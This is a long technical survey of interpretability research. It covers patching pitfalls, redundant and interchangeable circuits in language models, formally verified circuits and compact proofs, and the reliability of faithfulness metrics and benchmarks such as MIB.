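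Another problem with patching is that it can create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. In an example from the section on don't-cares, the designer simplifies the gate y = abx + a'cx to ax + a'c, because x is never 0 when a is 0. On the input 001, x is 1 and both versions output 1. If someone patches x to 0, the original gate outputs 0 and the simplified one still outputs 1. By this test, x matters in one device but not in the other. This reflects a real difference in their wiring, but their outputs agree on every real input.

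Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar effect in a language model. Setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations barely varied between questions, so zero was far outside their usual range. The model depended on the neurons' nearly constant signal, but there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city. *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that the choice of replacement values can even reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

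### Missing the backups

Suppose a circuit for the ring function ORs all six of its prime implicants. Every input with output 1 makes exactly two of them true, so switching off any one implicant never changes the output. Someone who tested the implicants one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects the two directions of patching. Noising starts with the clean prompt and substitutes a corrupted value, while denoising starts with the corrupted prompt and restores a clean one. The table shows a component with two inputs, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt.

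| How the component combines its inputs | Clean output | After noising one input | Corrupted output | After denoising one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Addition | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising therefore misses OR-like redundancy, and denoising misses ANDs. Most discovery methods use noising. A greedy search such as ACDC finds one branch of an OR, because after it deletes one input, the other becomes necessary. Attribution patching scores each input separately and misses both. Chen, Yang and colleagues recommend running both noising and denoising and comparing the results. Edges found only by noising belong to ANDs, those found only by denoising belong to ORs, and those found by both belong to additions. The two searches need matching thresholds, or some addition edges will be misclassified.

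GPT-2's indirect-object circuit contains backup heads, which took over when Wang and colleagues disabled the main name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of only 0.14 from patching the main group, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When they also held later components at their original values to stop them from compensating, the main group's effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60. But holding components fixed also creates unusual combinations of activations, and fixing all the eligible ones made JuntaLearner's circuits worse on GPT-2 and Llama.

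Chen, Jin and colleagues found a path of three edges, through the first MLP and one attention head, that gets 86.7 percent of indirect-object prompts right on its own. Removing any one of these edges from the full model lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but removing any two lowers it to about 31 percent.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided the limits of heuristics by using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, then tested every subnetwork and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. They could interpret the neurons in each one as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

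Some of the 85 may lie inside others, because the count includes every subnetwork that works, not only the irredundant ones. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, possibly because it left less spare capacity.

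Chen, Jin and colleagues found two circuits in GPT-2 for the indirect-object task, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, but they shared only 96 edges, about 4 percent of their union. In 20 runs of the method that penalizes overlap, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

Many different circuits can pass this test of accuracy, because they have to get only one comparison right. When Chen, Jin and colleagues ran edge pruning with that goal, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6 percent of their combined edges. Requiring the circuit to match the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary raised this to 34 percent. *ApproxBrain* (2026) found the same pattern in a simulated neural system based on a map of biological connections. At a tight error tolerance, the search found only one smallest set of neurons, but doubling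 the tolerance allowed at least three sets of almost the same size. A looser requirement acts like a larger don't-care set, which gives the search more valid answers.

Yavuz looked for alternatives within groups of 12 neurons by testing all 4,096 subsets of each group. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Giving the 12 neurons their values from a question about the first step alone usually made the model favor the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". In Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough for the *Lion King* question. Yavuz then checked whether two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Among questions where the full group did so, such pairs existed for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. They were more common when the model had been less confident in its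 original answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

### Redundancy as a fact about the model

Some researchers think it is a mistake to expect a single answer. Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that a model normally uses several largely separate mechanisms for the same task, and that each circuit is one of many valid ones. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) suggests that redundancy is a general property of models with more parameters than they need. In the gene-data model it examined, removing three related features together had only 59 percent of the effect expected from removing each separately. Méloux and colleagues add that several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is only to predict or control the model.

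In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different structures also work differently. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed in structure, and those for rare words were larger. But edges found with only one kind of prompt also helped on the others, and swapping internal activations between common and rare words revealed no difference in the computation. As a check, they trained small models to use two separate mechanisms, and the same tests distinguished the two. They conclude that discovery algorithms sample from a class of interchangeable circuits.

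This is good evidence that the differences they saw don't reflect separate mechanisms for common and rare words, but it doesn't make any single circuit a full description. In logic minimization, the designer can leave out the ring's other minimum cover because the device needs only one. A trained model contains all its alternative paths at once, so an engineer who disables one needs to know about the others.

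Makou and colleagues suggest running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. In all but the smallest of their models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Voting can fail if the alternatives are as separate as the ring's two minimum covers, which share no cubes. If half the runs returned each cover, no cube would have a majority.

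## Circuits with proofs and the cost of exactness

Researchers usually test a model circuit on a sample of prompts, so a circuit that passes every test may still fail on a prompt outside the sample. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search small image networks for model circuits and prove that each one they find stays close to the full network on every input in a chosen region.

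### A miter for a network and its circuit

The proofs come from a neural-network verifier, which tries to prove that no input in a given region produces a forbidden output. A verifier accepts one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join two. They place a copy of the model circuit beside the full network, feed the same input to both, and hold the components outside the circuit at fixed values, such as 0. The verifier then has to prove that

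|G(z) − C(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the region

Here G(z) is the full network's score for the correct class, C(z) is the model circuit's score and δ is the tolerance. The region contains every image that differs from one of a few reference images by at most ε in each pixel.

This is a hardware miter with a tolerance, like the error miters for approximate circuits. But a hardware check covers every allowed input, while this one covers only these regions, which are a tiny part of all possible images. Merging equal signals, which makes large hardware checks feasible, would help less here. A first-layer neuron that the circuit keeps has the same value in both copies, but neurons in later layers receive different inputs, so most of them agree only approximately.

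A second version of the encoding varies the patched values. The circuit runs on a reference image, while the full network runs on another image from the region and supplies the activations for everything outside the circuit. The verifier has to show that the output stays within the tolerance for every choice of that other image. A third version, with three copies, varies both images at once.

### What the guarantee costs

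Hadad and colleagues tested four networks. The one for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has 34 neurons and 10,479 parameters. The other three are convolutional, and their components are filters that each detect one pattern across the whole image. One classifies photographs (CIFAR-10), another classifies German traffic signs (GTSRB), and the third estimates control values for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway (TaxiNet).

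Both search methods delete components one at a time. The sampling method accepts a deletion if the score stays within the tolerance on three test images. The certified method also requires a proof that the score stays within the tolerance throughout the region around those images. The table gives averages over at least 100 such sets of images, with all deleted components fixed at 0.

| Data set | Components in the network | Sampled: seconds | Sampled: size | Sampled: held over the region | Certified: seconds | Certified: size | Certified: held over the region |
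|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.23 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 | 19.2 | 100% |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 | 15.8 | 100% |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.11 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 | 29.6 | 100% |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.01 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 | 6.8 | 100% |

The certified circuits hold in every case by construction, so it is more useful to compare them with sampled circuits on time and size. On CIFAR-10, the certified circuits had fewer than three extra filters but took about 13,000 times as long to find. The figures for sampled circuits leave out the 1 to 5 percent of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

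A sampled circuit fails this test if any image in the region pushes it past the tolerance, so the failure rate depends heavily on the size of the region. On MNIST, 46 percent of the sampled circuits passed when each pixel could change by 0.005, but none passed at 0.05. Over the same range, the certified circuits grew from an average of 14.5 neurons to 28.8, which is most of the network. On TaxiNet, doubling ε from the value in the table raised the average to 7.9 of the 8 filters. A circuit guaranteed over a large enough region can therefore include almost the whole network.

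The result also depends on what the circuit has to preserve. When it only had to keep the correct class ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin, 73 percent of the sampled MNIST circuits met this requirement, with 5.2 neurons on average, compared with 12.0 for the certified circuits.

Patching with zeros or average values was no safer. When the verifier checked these circuits against activations from a whole region of images, 33 to 63 percent held, depending on the data set and the method. The CIFAR-10 results exclude the 31 percent of cases that timed out. Certified circuits took 3 to 90 minutes to find and were about the same size, though on MNIST they were smaller, with 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zero patching, probably because activations from a similar image disturb the network less than zeros do.

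### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues define four grades of "minimal" and illustrate them with a toy network of six nodes. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are bits, and the output is the exclusive-or of all the nodes:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network returns x₂. A model circuit is a subset of the nodes, and it is faithful if the exclusive-or of its nodes is also x₂. Of the 64 subsets, 16 are faithful.

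| Grade | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example | Subsets that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node breaks it | All six nodes | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ | 1 |

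Quasi-minimality excludes nothing here, since even the whole network qualifies. Hadad and colleagues use the first five nodes as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but by their own definitions it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output. The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is locally minimal too, even though v₂ and v₃ can be removed together. Nothing can be removed from the circuit v₂, v₄, but it is still twice as large as necessary. It resembles the ring's four-cube cover, which is irredundant but not minimum.

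Stronger grades of minimality require more checks. For a network with 72 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about seven checks, while one pass of deletions takes 72. Repeating the pass until nothing more can be deleted gives a locally minimal circuit, but in the worst case this takes 2,628 checks, each of which may take most of a minute.

### When greedy deletion can be trusted

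For covers, local minimality and subset-minimality are the same. Adding a cube never uncovers an input, so if two cubes can be removed together, either one can be removed alone. A test like this, where adding parts never turns a pass into a fail, is called monotonic. The test in the toy network isn't monotonic, because v₁ alone is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not.

If the test is monotonic, a single pass of deletions always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the pass keeps component c because the circuit fails the test without it. Removing c after further deletions would leave a subset of the circuit that failed, and that subset must fail too.

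Without monotonicity, even repeated deletion passes can stop while a smaller circuit would still work. Hadad and colleagues give the example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. For inputs between 0 and 1, removing any one of the three terms changes the result, so deletion keeps them all, even though the last term alone would be enough.

Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined test, which varies the input and the patched values together, is monotonic under two conditions. The patching images, which supply the patched values, must include every image on which the circuit runs, and any mixture of activations from different patching images must also occur on some single patching image. Adding a component to the circuit then replaces its patched value with one the test already covered, so there are no new cases to check.

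The second condition is hard to meet, as the toy network shows. Suppose the nodes outside the circuit take their values from a different input. The circuit containing only v₁ still works, because v₂ and v₃ receive the same patched value and cancel, as do v₄ and v₅. If we add v₂ to the circuit, it follows the current input while v₃ still follows the other one, so they may no longer cancel. Requiring the circuit to work for every mixture of patched values would make the test monotonic, but the smallest faithful circuit would grow from one node to five.

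In the experiments, the patching region contains the input region, so the first condition holds. The second depends on the trained network. It will often fail because neurons in later layers depend on those in earlier ones, and when it fails, subset-minimality is no longer guaranteed.

### Lower bounds from blocking sets

A monotonic test also makes it possible to prove how small a model circuit could be. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full network breaks the behaviour. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set, so blocking sets play the same role as the counterexamples in the search for a classifier's minimum reasons. The smallest set of components that includes at least one from every blocking set found so far is called a minimum hitting set, and no faithful circuit can be smaller than it. If the minimum hitting set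 is itself faithful, it is a cardinally minimal circuit.

Rudell's bound for covers uses the same idea. The cubes that contain a given input form a blocking set, because removing them all uncovers that input. Rudell counts blocking sets that share no cubes, while a hitting set also accounts for overlaps. With three inputs and three cubes that each contain a different pair of them, Rudell's bound is one, but the hitting set gives the correct answer, two.

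Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 MNIST images, looking for blocking sets of up to three neurons. Each image took thousands of verifier calls, which they spread over 14 parallel workers. No circuit was smaller than its bound. In some runs, the circuit from a single pass of deletions matched the bound, and some hitting sets were themselves faithful. If the test was monotonic, those circuits were the smallest possible. Heuristic searches for model circuits seldom provide such a limit on how much smaller a circuit could be.

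### Explanations that shorten a proof

These proofs show that a model circuit tracks the network, but they don't require anyone to understand what the circuit's parts do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use such an understanding to prove how accurate the whole model is. A correct explanation of the mechanism should reduce the work needed for the proof.

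They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights, and on average they are right on 99.92 percent of inputs. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and copies what it attends to.

Running a model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, proves its exact accuracy without any explanation of how it works. A proof that the accuracy is at least 0 takes no computation but is useless. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, including the exhaustive one. Each combines a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the weights with an argument that the bound is valid for any weights. They measure a proof's length by the number of operations its program performs.

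| Proof | Proved accuracy, average | Operations, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Two numbers at a time | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without separating out averages | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Two numbers at a time, with simplified attention | 67.5% | 4 million |

The second proof uses the model's structure. If the model is right on certain inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it is also right on the more varied inputs that combine those inputs. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points.

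Shorter proofs have to take the worst case of each part of the model separately, which can make their bounds too pessimistic. The averages in the table reduce this error. Suppose one part contributes −10y to a score and another contributes 10y plus noise between −1 and 1, where y is 0 or 1. The separate worst cases are −10 and −1, for a total of −11, although the true total is never below −1. Moving the average of the second part, 10y, into the first raises the bound to −1. This works only if someone has noticed that the second part depends mainly on y.

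The simplified attention in the last row assumes that the scores depend only on the size of the number attended to. Among the 151 models, those that fit this assumption more closely generally got a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. For the strategy with the clearest trend, closeness of fit explained about 41 percent of the variation in the bound.

Errors can also multiply. Treating the final table of attention scores as a single pattern causes only a small error. Simplifying each of the matrices that produce the table also causes small errors, but a proof that doesn't track how these combine has to allow for the worst case, and the bound becomes vacuous. Gross and colleagues also report that none of their proofs led to a qualitatively new insight about the models.

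### A failed proof as evidence

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Earlier researchers had given two different accounts of how such networks work.

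Their program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. Because this network is symmetric, one run is enough to find the margin by which it scores the right answer above the others on every input. The program then calculates a bound on how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealized ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right.

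The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It established an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks, but established nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks departed from their explanation in specific ways. One of the earlier accounts, turned into a proof in the same way, gave a lower bound of 0 on accuracy for all 100 networks.

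Wu and colleagues don't regard a vacuous bound as strong evidence against an explanation. The earlier account described real features of the neurons but left too much unspecified, and their translation of it into a proof may have made the bound looser than necessary. Interventions on activations didn't settle the matter either, because the tests that had seemed to support the account gave similar results on a network to which it could not apply.

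A proof also shows which parts of a model an explanation leaves out. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that earlier accounts of networks trained on clock arithmetic either left the MLP unexplained or listed its output for every input, which compresses nothing. Wu and colleagues credit the follow-up work with showing that the MLP approximates an integral, so its error can be bounded without checking every input.

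### How far proofs reach

Someone had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general procedure based on a crosscoder, which describes the activations in many layers with one shared set of features. The procedure limits the error layer by layer:

error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

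K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds 0.1 of new error, the bound is 1.5 after four layers and over 100 after ten. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the procedure gives a useful bound within a single MLP layer but a vacuous one for the whole model. Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. With only the strongest feature kept at each neuron, a crosscoder trained to avoid this retained 63 percent of its full performance in the middle layer, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder.

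Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove weaker results so that their method can handle larger models. They ask whether an attention head keeps attending most to the same token when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. Two heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit were both thought to detect a repeated name. For changes of up to 0.0005, the method certified one head on all 60 test prompts and the other on only one prompt.

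In GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1 percent of the cases it tried in the second layer, taking about 45 minutes per sample. A direct search for counterexamples found none in 90.9 percent of cases, so many of the uncertified ones may also be stable. Beyond the first layer, the certificates depend on an error estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor, so they are not full proofs.

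| Work | Largest model | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | One attention layer, 8,320 weights | Accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs |
| Wu and colleagues | One hidden layer | Accuracy over all 14,400 inputs |
| Hadad and colleagues | Image network with 72 filters | Agreement with a model circuit near three images |
| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | 33 million parameters | Error within one MLP layer |
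| Zhang and colleagues | 355 million parameters | Where heads in the second layer attend, for very small changes |

Most proofs about a complete transformer's output cover only very small models. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) prove in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* that after certain strings, no further text up to a given length can change the model's output. They tested this on a single-layer transformer. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, and certified its predicted next word against the 20 most likely words in 45 of 50 cases, but against the whole vocabulary in only 20 of the 50.

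The changes they allow are also too small to replace a word. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token. Such a certificate therefore applies only to one prompt and to nearby points that no typed text can produce.

### Complete circuits or useful findings

Researchers disagree about whether complete explanations are worth this much effort. Leo Gao, whose work on weight-sparse transformers aims at models with simpler circuits, defends the ambitious goal of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He expects a deep understanding to still apply when models change. Neel Nanda argues for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers work on real models and judge a finding by whether it helps with a task, even if the understanding behind it is partial.

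The group networks support Gao's position. The earlier accounts were partly right, but nobody could see how much they left out until a proof failed. Partial findings can also mislead an engineer who doesn't know about a model's backup paths.

Nanda's side can cite the table above, where the exact methods either work only on toy models or prove only narrow claims. People already use far larger models and need to find faults in them. A finding can also be useful without a proof. If changing a component reliably removes a fault in testing, an engineer may not need to know everything else the component does.

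As a compromise, some researchers propose proving limited claims about limited sets of inputs. Software engineers work this way when they prove that one routine handles memory safely without trying to prove that the whole browser never crashes. The compromise is useful only if the sets include the inputs that matter, and the sets that verifiers can handle for language models are still much too small.

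The dispute is partly about whether short, complete explanations exist. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why small errors in a network don't add up. If so, a worst-case proof would have to be long no matter how well researchers understood the main mechanism. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of the unexplained parts instead of assuming the worst. This could work on larger models, but it would no longer rule out rare failures, such as the Pentium's division error.

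## Faithfulness scores and benchmarks for interpretability methods

Most model circuits come without a proof, so researchers judge them by a score on a sample of prompts. The usual score uses logits, the numbers a language model gives to possible next words before converting them to probabilities. On the indirect-object task, the logit difference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A common definition of faithfulness is

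faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the average logit difference, C is the model circuit, G is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component patched. A circuit that scores 1, or 100 percent, favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does.

Researchers then pick a threshold. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the smallest circuit that reaches 85 percent. For weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues kept the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss on the task. ACDC limits the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's next-word probabilities are from the full model's. But it applies the limit to each deleted edge separately, so thousands of small permitted changes can add up to a large one. No theory determines where any of these thresholds should be.

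Attribution graphs need a different measure because their error terms always make the output match the model's. A better measure is the share of the output that comes from the error terms. If features add 6 to the chosen word's logit and error terms add 4, the graph leaves 40 percent of that logit unexplained.

### What an average can hide

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of ten prompts, and patching everything reduces it to 0.

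| Prompts | Full model | Model circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of the ten | 4 | 5 | 125% |
| The other two | 4 | −2 | −50% |
| Average | 4 | 3.6 | 90% |

The circuit passes an 85 percent threshold despite giving the wrong answer on two prompts, because its excess on the other eight makes up for them. The average distance between the two columns is 2, half of the full model's logit difference. This distance corresponds to the mean error distance of an approximate logic circuit.

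This problem affects the best-known model circuit. Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit recovered 87 percent of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that it scored tens of thousands of percent on a few. The circuit also did better when the repeated name was the first of the two.

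A faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 2 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 61 percent, but calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 275 percent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gave their circuit the lower of the two possible scores. The animacy study averaged the percentages.

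### How patching changes the score

A researcher who tests a circuit has to decide what counts as a component, whether to patch components or edges, and which values to substitute at which word positions. They must also choose whether to start from the clean or the corrupted prompt, and whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

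They then varied these choices for the indirect-object circuit. Patching edges instead of whole components raised the score, to a median well over 100 percent when they kept the circuit's original word positions, but patching at every position lowered it. Some combinations gave scores below 0. Wang and colleagues might have chosen different edges if they had seen these scores.

Makou and colleagues point out that most studies keep all the outgoing connections of each selected component. This can inflate the score, because the components can then use connections that the discovery method never identified.

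Some of these disagreements arise because different patching methods measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a small transformer built by Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights. The program computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's signal with its signal from another prompt therefore changes nothing, so this test excludes the edge from the circuit, but replacing the signal with zeros removes the positions and breaks the model, so the edge counts as part of the circuit under that method.

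Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuit by replacing activations with zeros, but searched for it by replacing them with activations from other prompts, so their discovery methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, all three methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

The worse of two circuits can also get the better faithfulness score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size that four discovery methods had found for four language-model tasks. On three tasks, they counted a circuit as better if it more often gave the full model's answer on new prompts. On the fourth, they counted it as better if it gave more correct answers. When they replaced signals outside the circuit with signals from other prompts, the worse circuit had the better KL divergence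 score in 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the discovery method. When they used zeros instead, the figure over all methods was 41 percent.

Geng and colleagues blame the wrong rankings on the patched signals, which change the inputs to the components that the circuit keeps. For each of 100 wrong rankings, they restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking when restored, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones.

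The errors were often small, though. With signals from other prompts, the preferred circuit was on average only one or two percentage points worse, but with zeros the average loss reached 12 points for one method. Geng and colleagues' standard also comes from a patched run, so the experiment shows that two measures disagree but not that either identifies the true mechanism.

### Testing the criteria

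Wang and colleagues' other two criteria, completeness and minimality, also have problems. Niels and Iván, two participants in a research training programme, analysed a toy model in which component A does the whole task and two other components always output −1 and +1, which cancel out. The circuit containing all three components counts as minimal even though A alone is enough, as in Hadad and colleagues' example with cancelling terms.

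The completeness test gives equally odd results. The circuit of A and +1 fails it, and removing +1 is one way to make the circuit "complete". The results also depend on how finely the researcher divides the model. If the two constants count as a single component, that component can be removed, so the full circuit is no longer minimal.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced fixed thresholds with statistical tests:

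- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts.
- Independence: after the circuit is patched out, the remaining model's performance should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

The circuit in the ten-prompt example would fail the equivalence test on a larger sample with the same proportions, because it has the higher logit difference on 80 percent of the prompts.

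| Model circuit | Origin | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" | Compiled by Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled by Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence | Discovered | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Discovered | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | Discovered | fail | fail | fail |
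| Naming a later year | Discovered | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the later-year circuit and a fifth from the indirect-object circuit without making either less faithful. But both circuits were more faithful than random ones containing 90 percent of the model, so they were not arbitrary selections of edges. Passing either of the first two tests means only that the test detected no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one.

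Later work adds other measures. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patch the circuit itself and measure how much of the task performance is lost. They then subtract the average loss on other tasks, because a circuit made of general-purpose components would otherwise seem important for every task. *CircuitKIT* scores circuits in six ways, including whether circuit discovery gives the same result on resampled data.

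All these tests evaluate outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's activations at each layer. Explanatory faithfulness is easiest to check when someone has deliberately built the mechanism into the model.

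### Models with a built-in answer

Tracr's models are exact, but their weights differ from those of trained models. InterpBench, a 2024 collection, narrows this gap. Its developers start with a similar program and train a new transformer to carry out the same computation in the same components. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) explains that the resulting weights are closer to those of ordinary models. It also shows that the training can fail, since only 8 of 30 further cases passed the check that the new model had reproduced the intended computation.

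An exhaustive search of a tiny network finds every circuit that works, including the smallest, but doesn't show which one is the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits for exclusive-or in one such search. InterpBench uses models trained to contain a known mechanism, but that mechanism may not get the best score. On one of its tasks, Geng and colleagues found that the built-in circuit reproduced 97.8 percent of the model's answers, while the circuits of the same size from one discovery method reproduced all of them.

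### MIB and its leaderboard

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that mainly uses ordinary trained models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, and answering simple multiple-choice and school science questions. A fifth model, trained the same way as InterpBench's models, has a known circuit for the indirect-object task.

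MIB avoids choosing a threshold by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model to all of it, and plotting faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. CPR is meant for finding components that help the model give the right answer, while CMD is meant for finding all components that affect the answer, including those that make the right answer less likely.

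In the first results, attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and clean prompts, did best overall. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later contest in which three teams submitted eight methods. One team averaged the scores of several methods and raised CPR for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task from 1.85 to 2.43. Another discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples, then chose among the rest by integer programming, a form of exact optimization, instead of greedily. This team got some of the best CMD scores, but its CMD for Llama on multiple-choice questions was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the integrated-gradients method. On the indirect-object and arithmetic tasks, the best CMD scores were already 0.03 or lower, which leaves little room for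 improvement.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger jump in CPR. Its method learns a single ranking of components by training with a different circuit size at each step. In September 2026, the method led the MIB leaderboard with an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. An average of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the model they are meant to explain, which they can do by leaving out components that work against that answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method with Arora and colleagues' published circuits on MIB. They found that most of the published circuits' lead in CPR came from this overshoot, and that their own method did better on CMD.

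Arora and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and add that CPR has another, which is that it gives half its weight to circuits containing more than half the model, so even a random ranking scores about 0.25. They propose counting how often the circuit favors the right answer, with more weight on small circuits. Their method also did well on that measure, so its lead isn't only due to how CPR is calculated.

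### Benchmarks for features

MIB's second track tests whether researchers can find where a model stores a variable. For example, computing 17 + 25 = 42 involves carrying a 1 from the last digits. If a researcher has found where the model stores the carry, replacing it with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, should change the answer to 32. The best result for Llama came from a method trained to find the variable, and the replacement worked 65 percent of the time.

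Many researchers look for such variables with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. On MIB, these features were no better than the original neurons. For the variable that holds the answer to a science question, neurons reached 99 percent in Gemma and 100 percent in Llama, while autoencoder features reached 89 and 94 percent.

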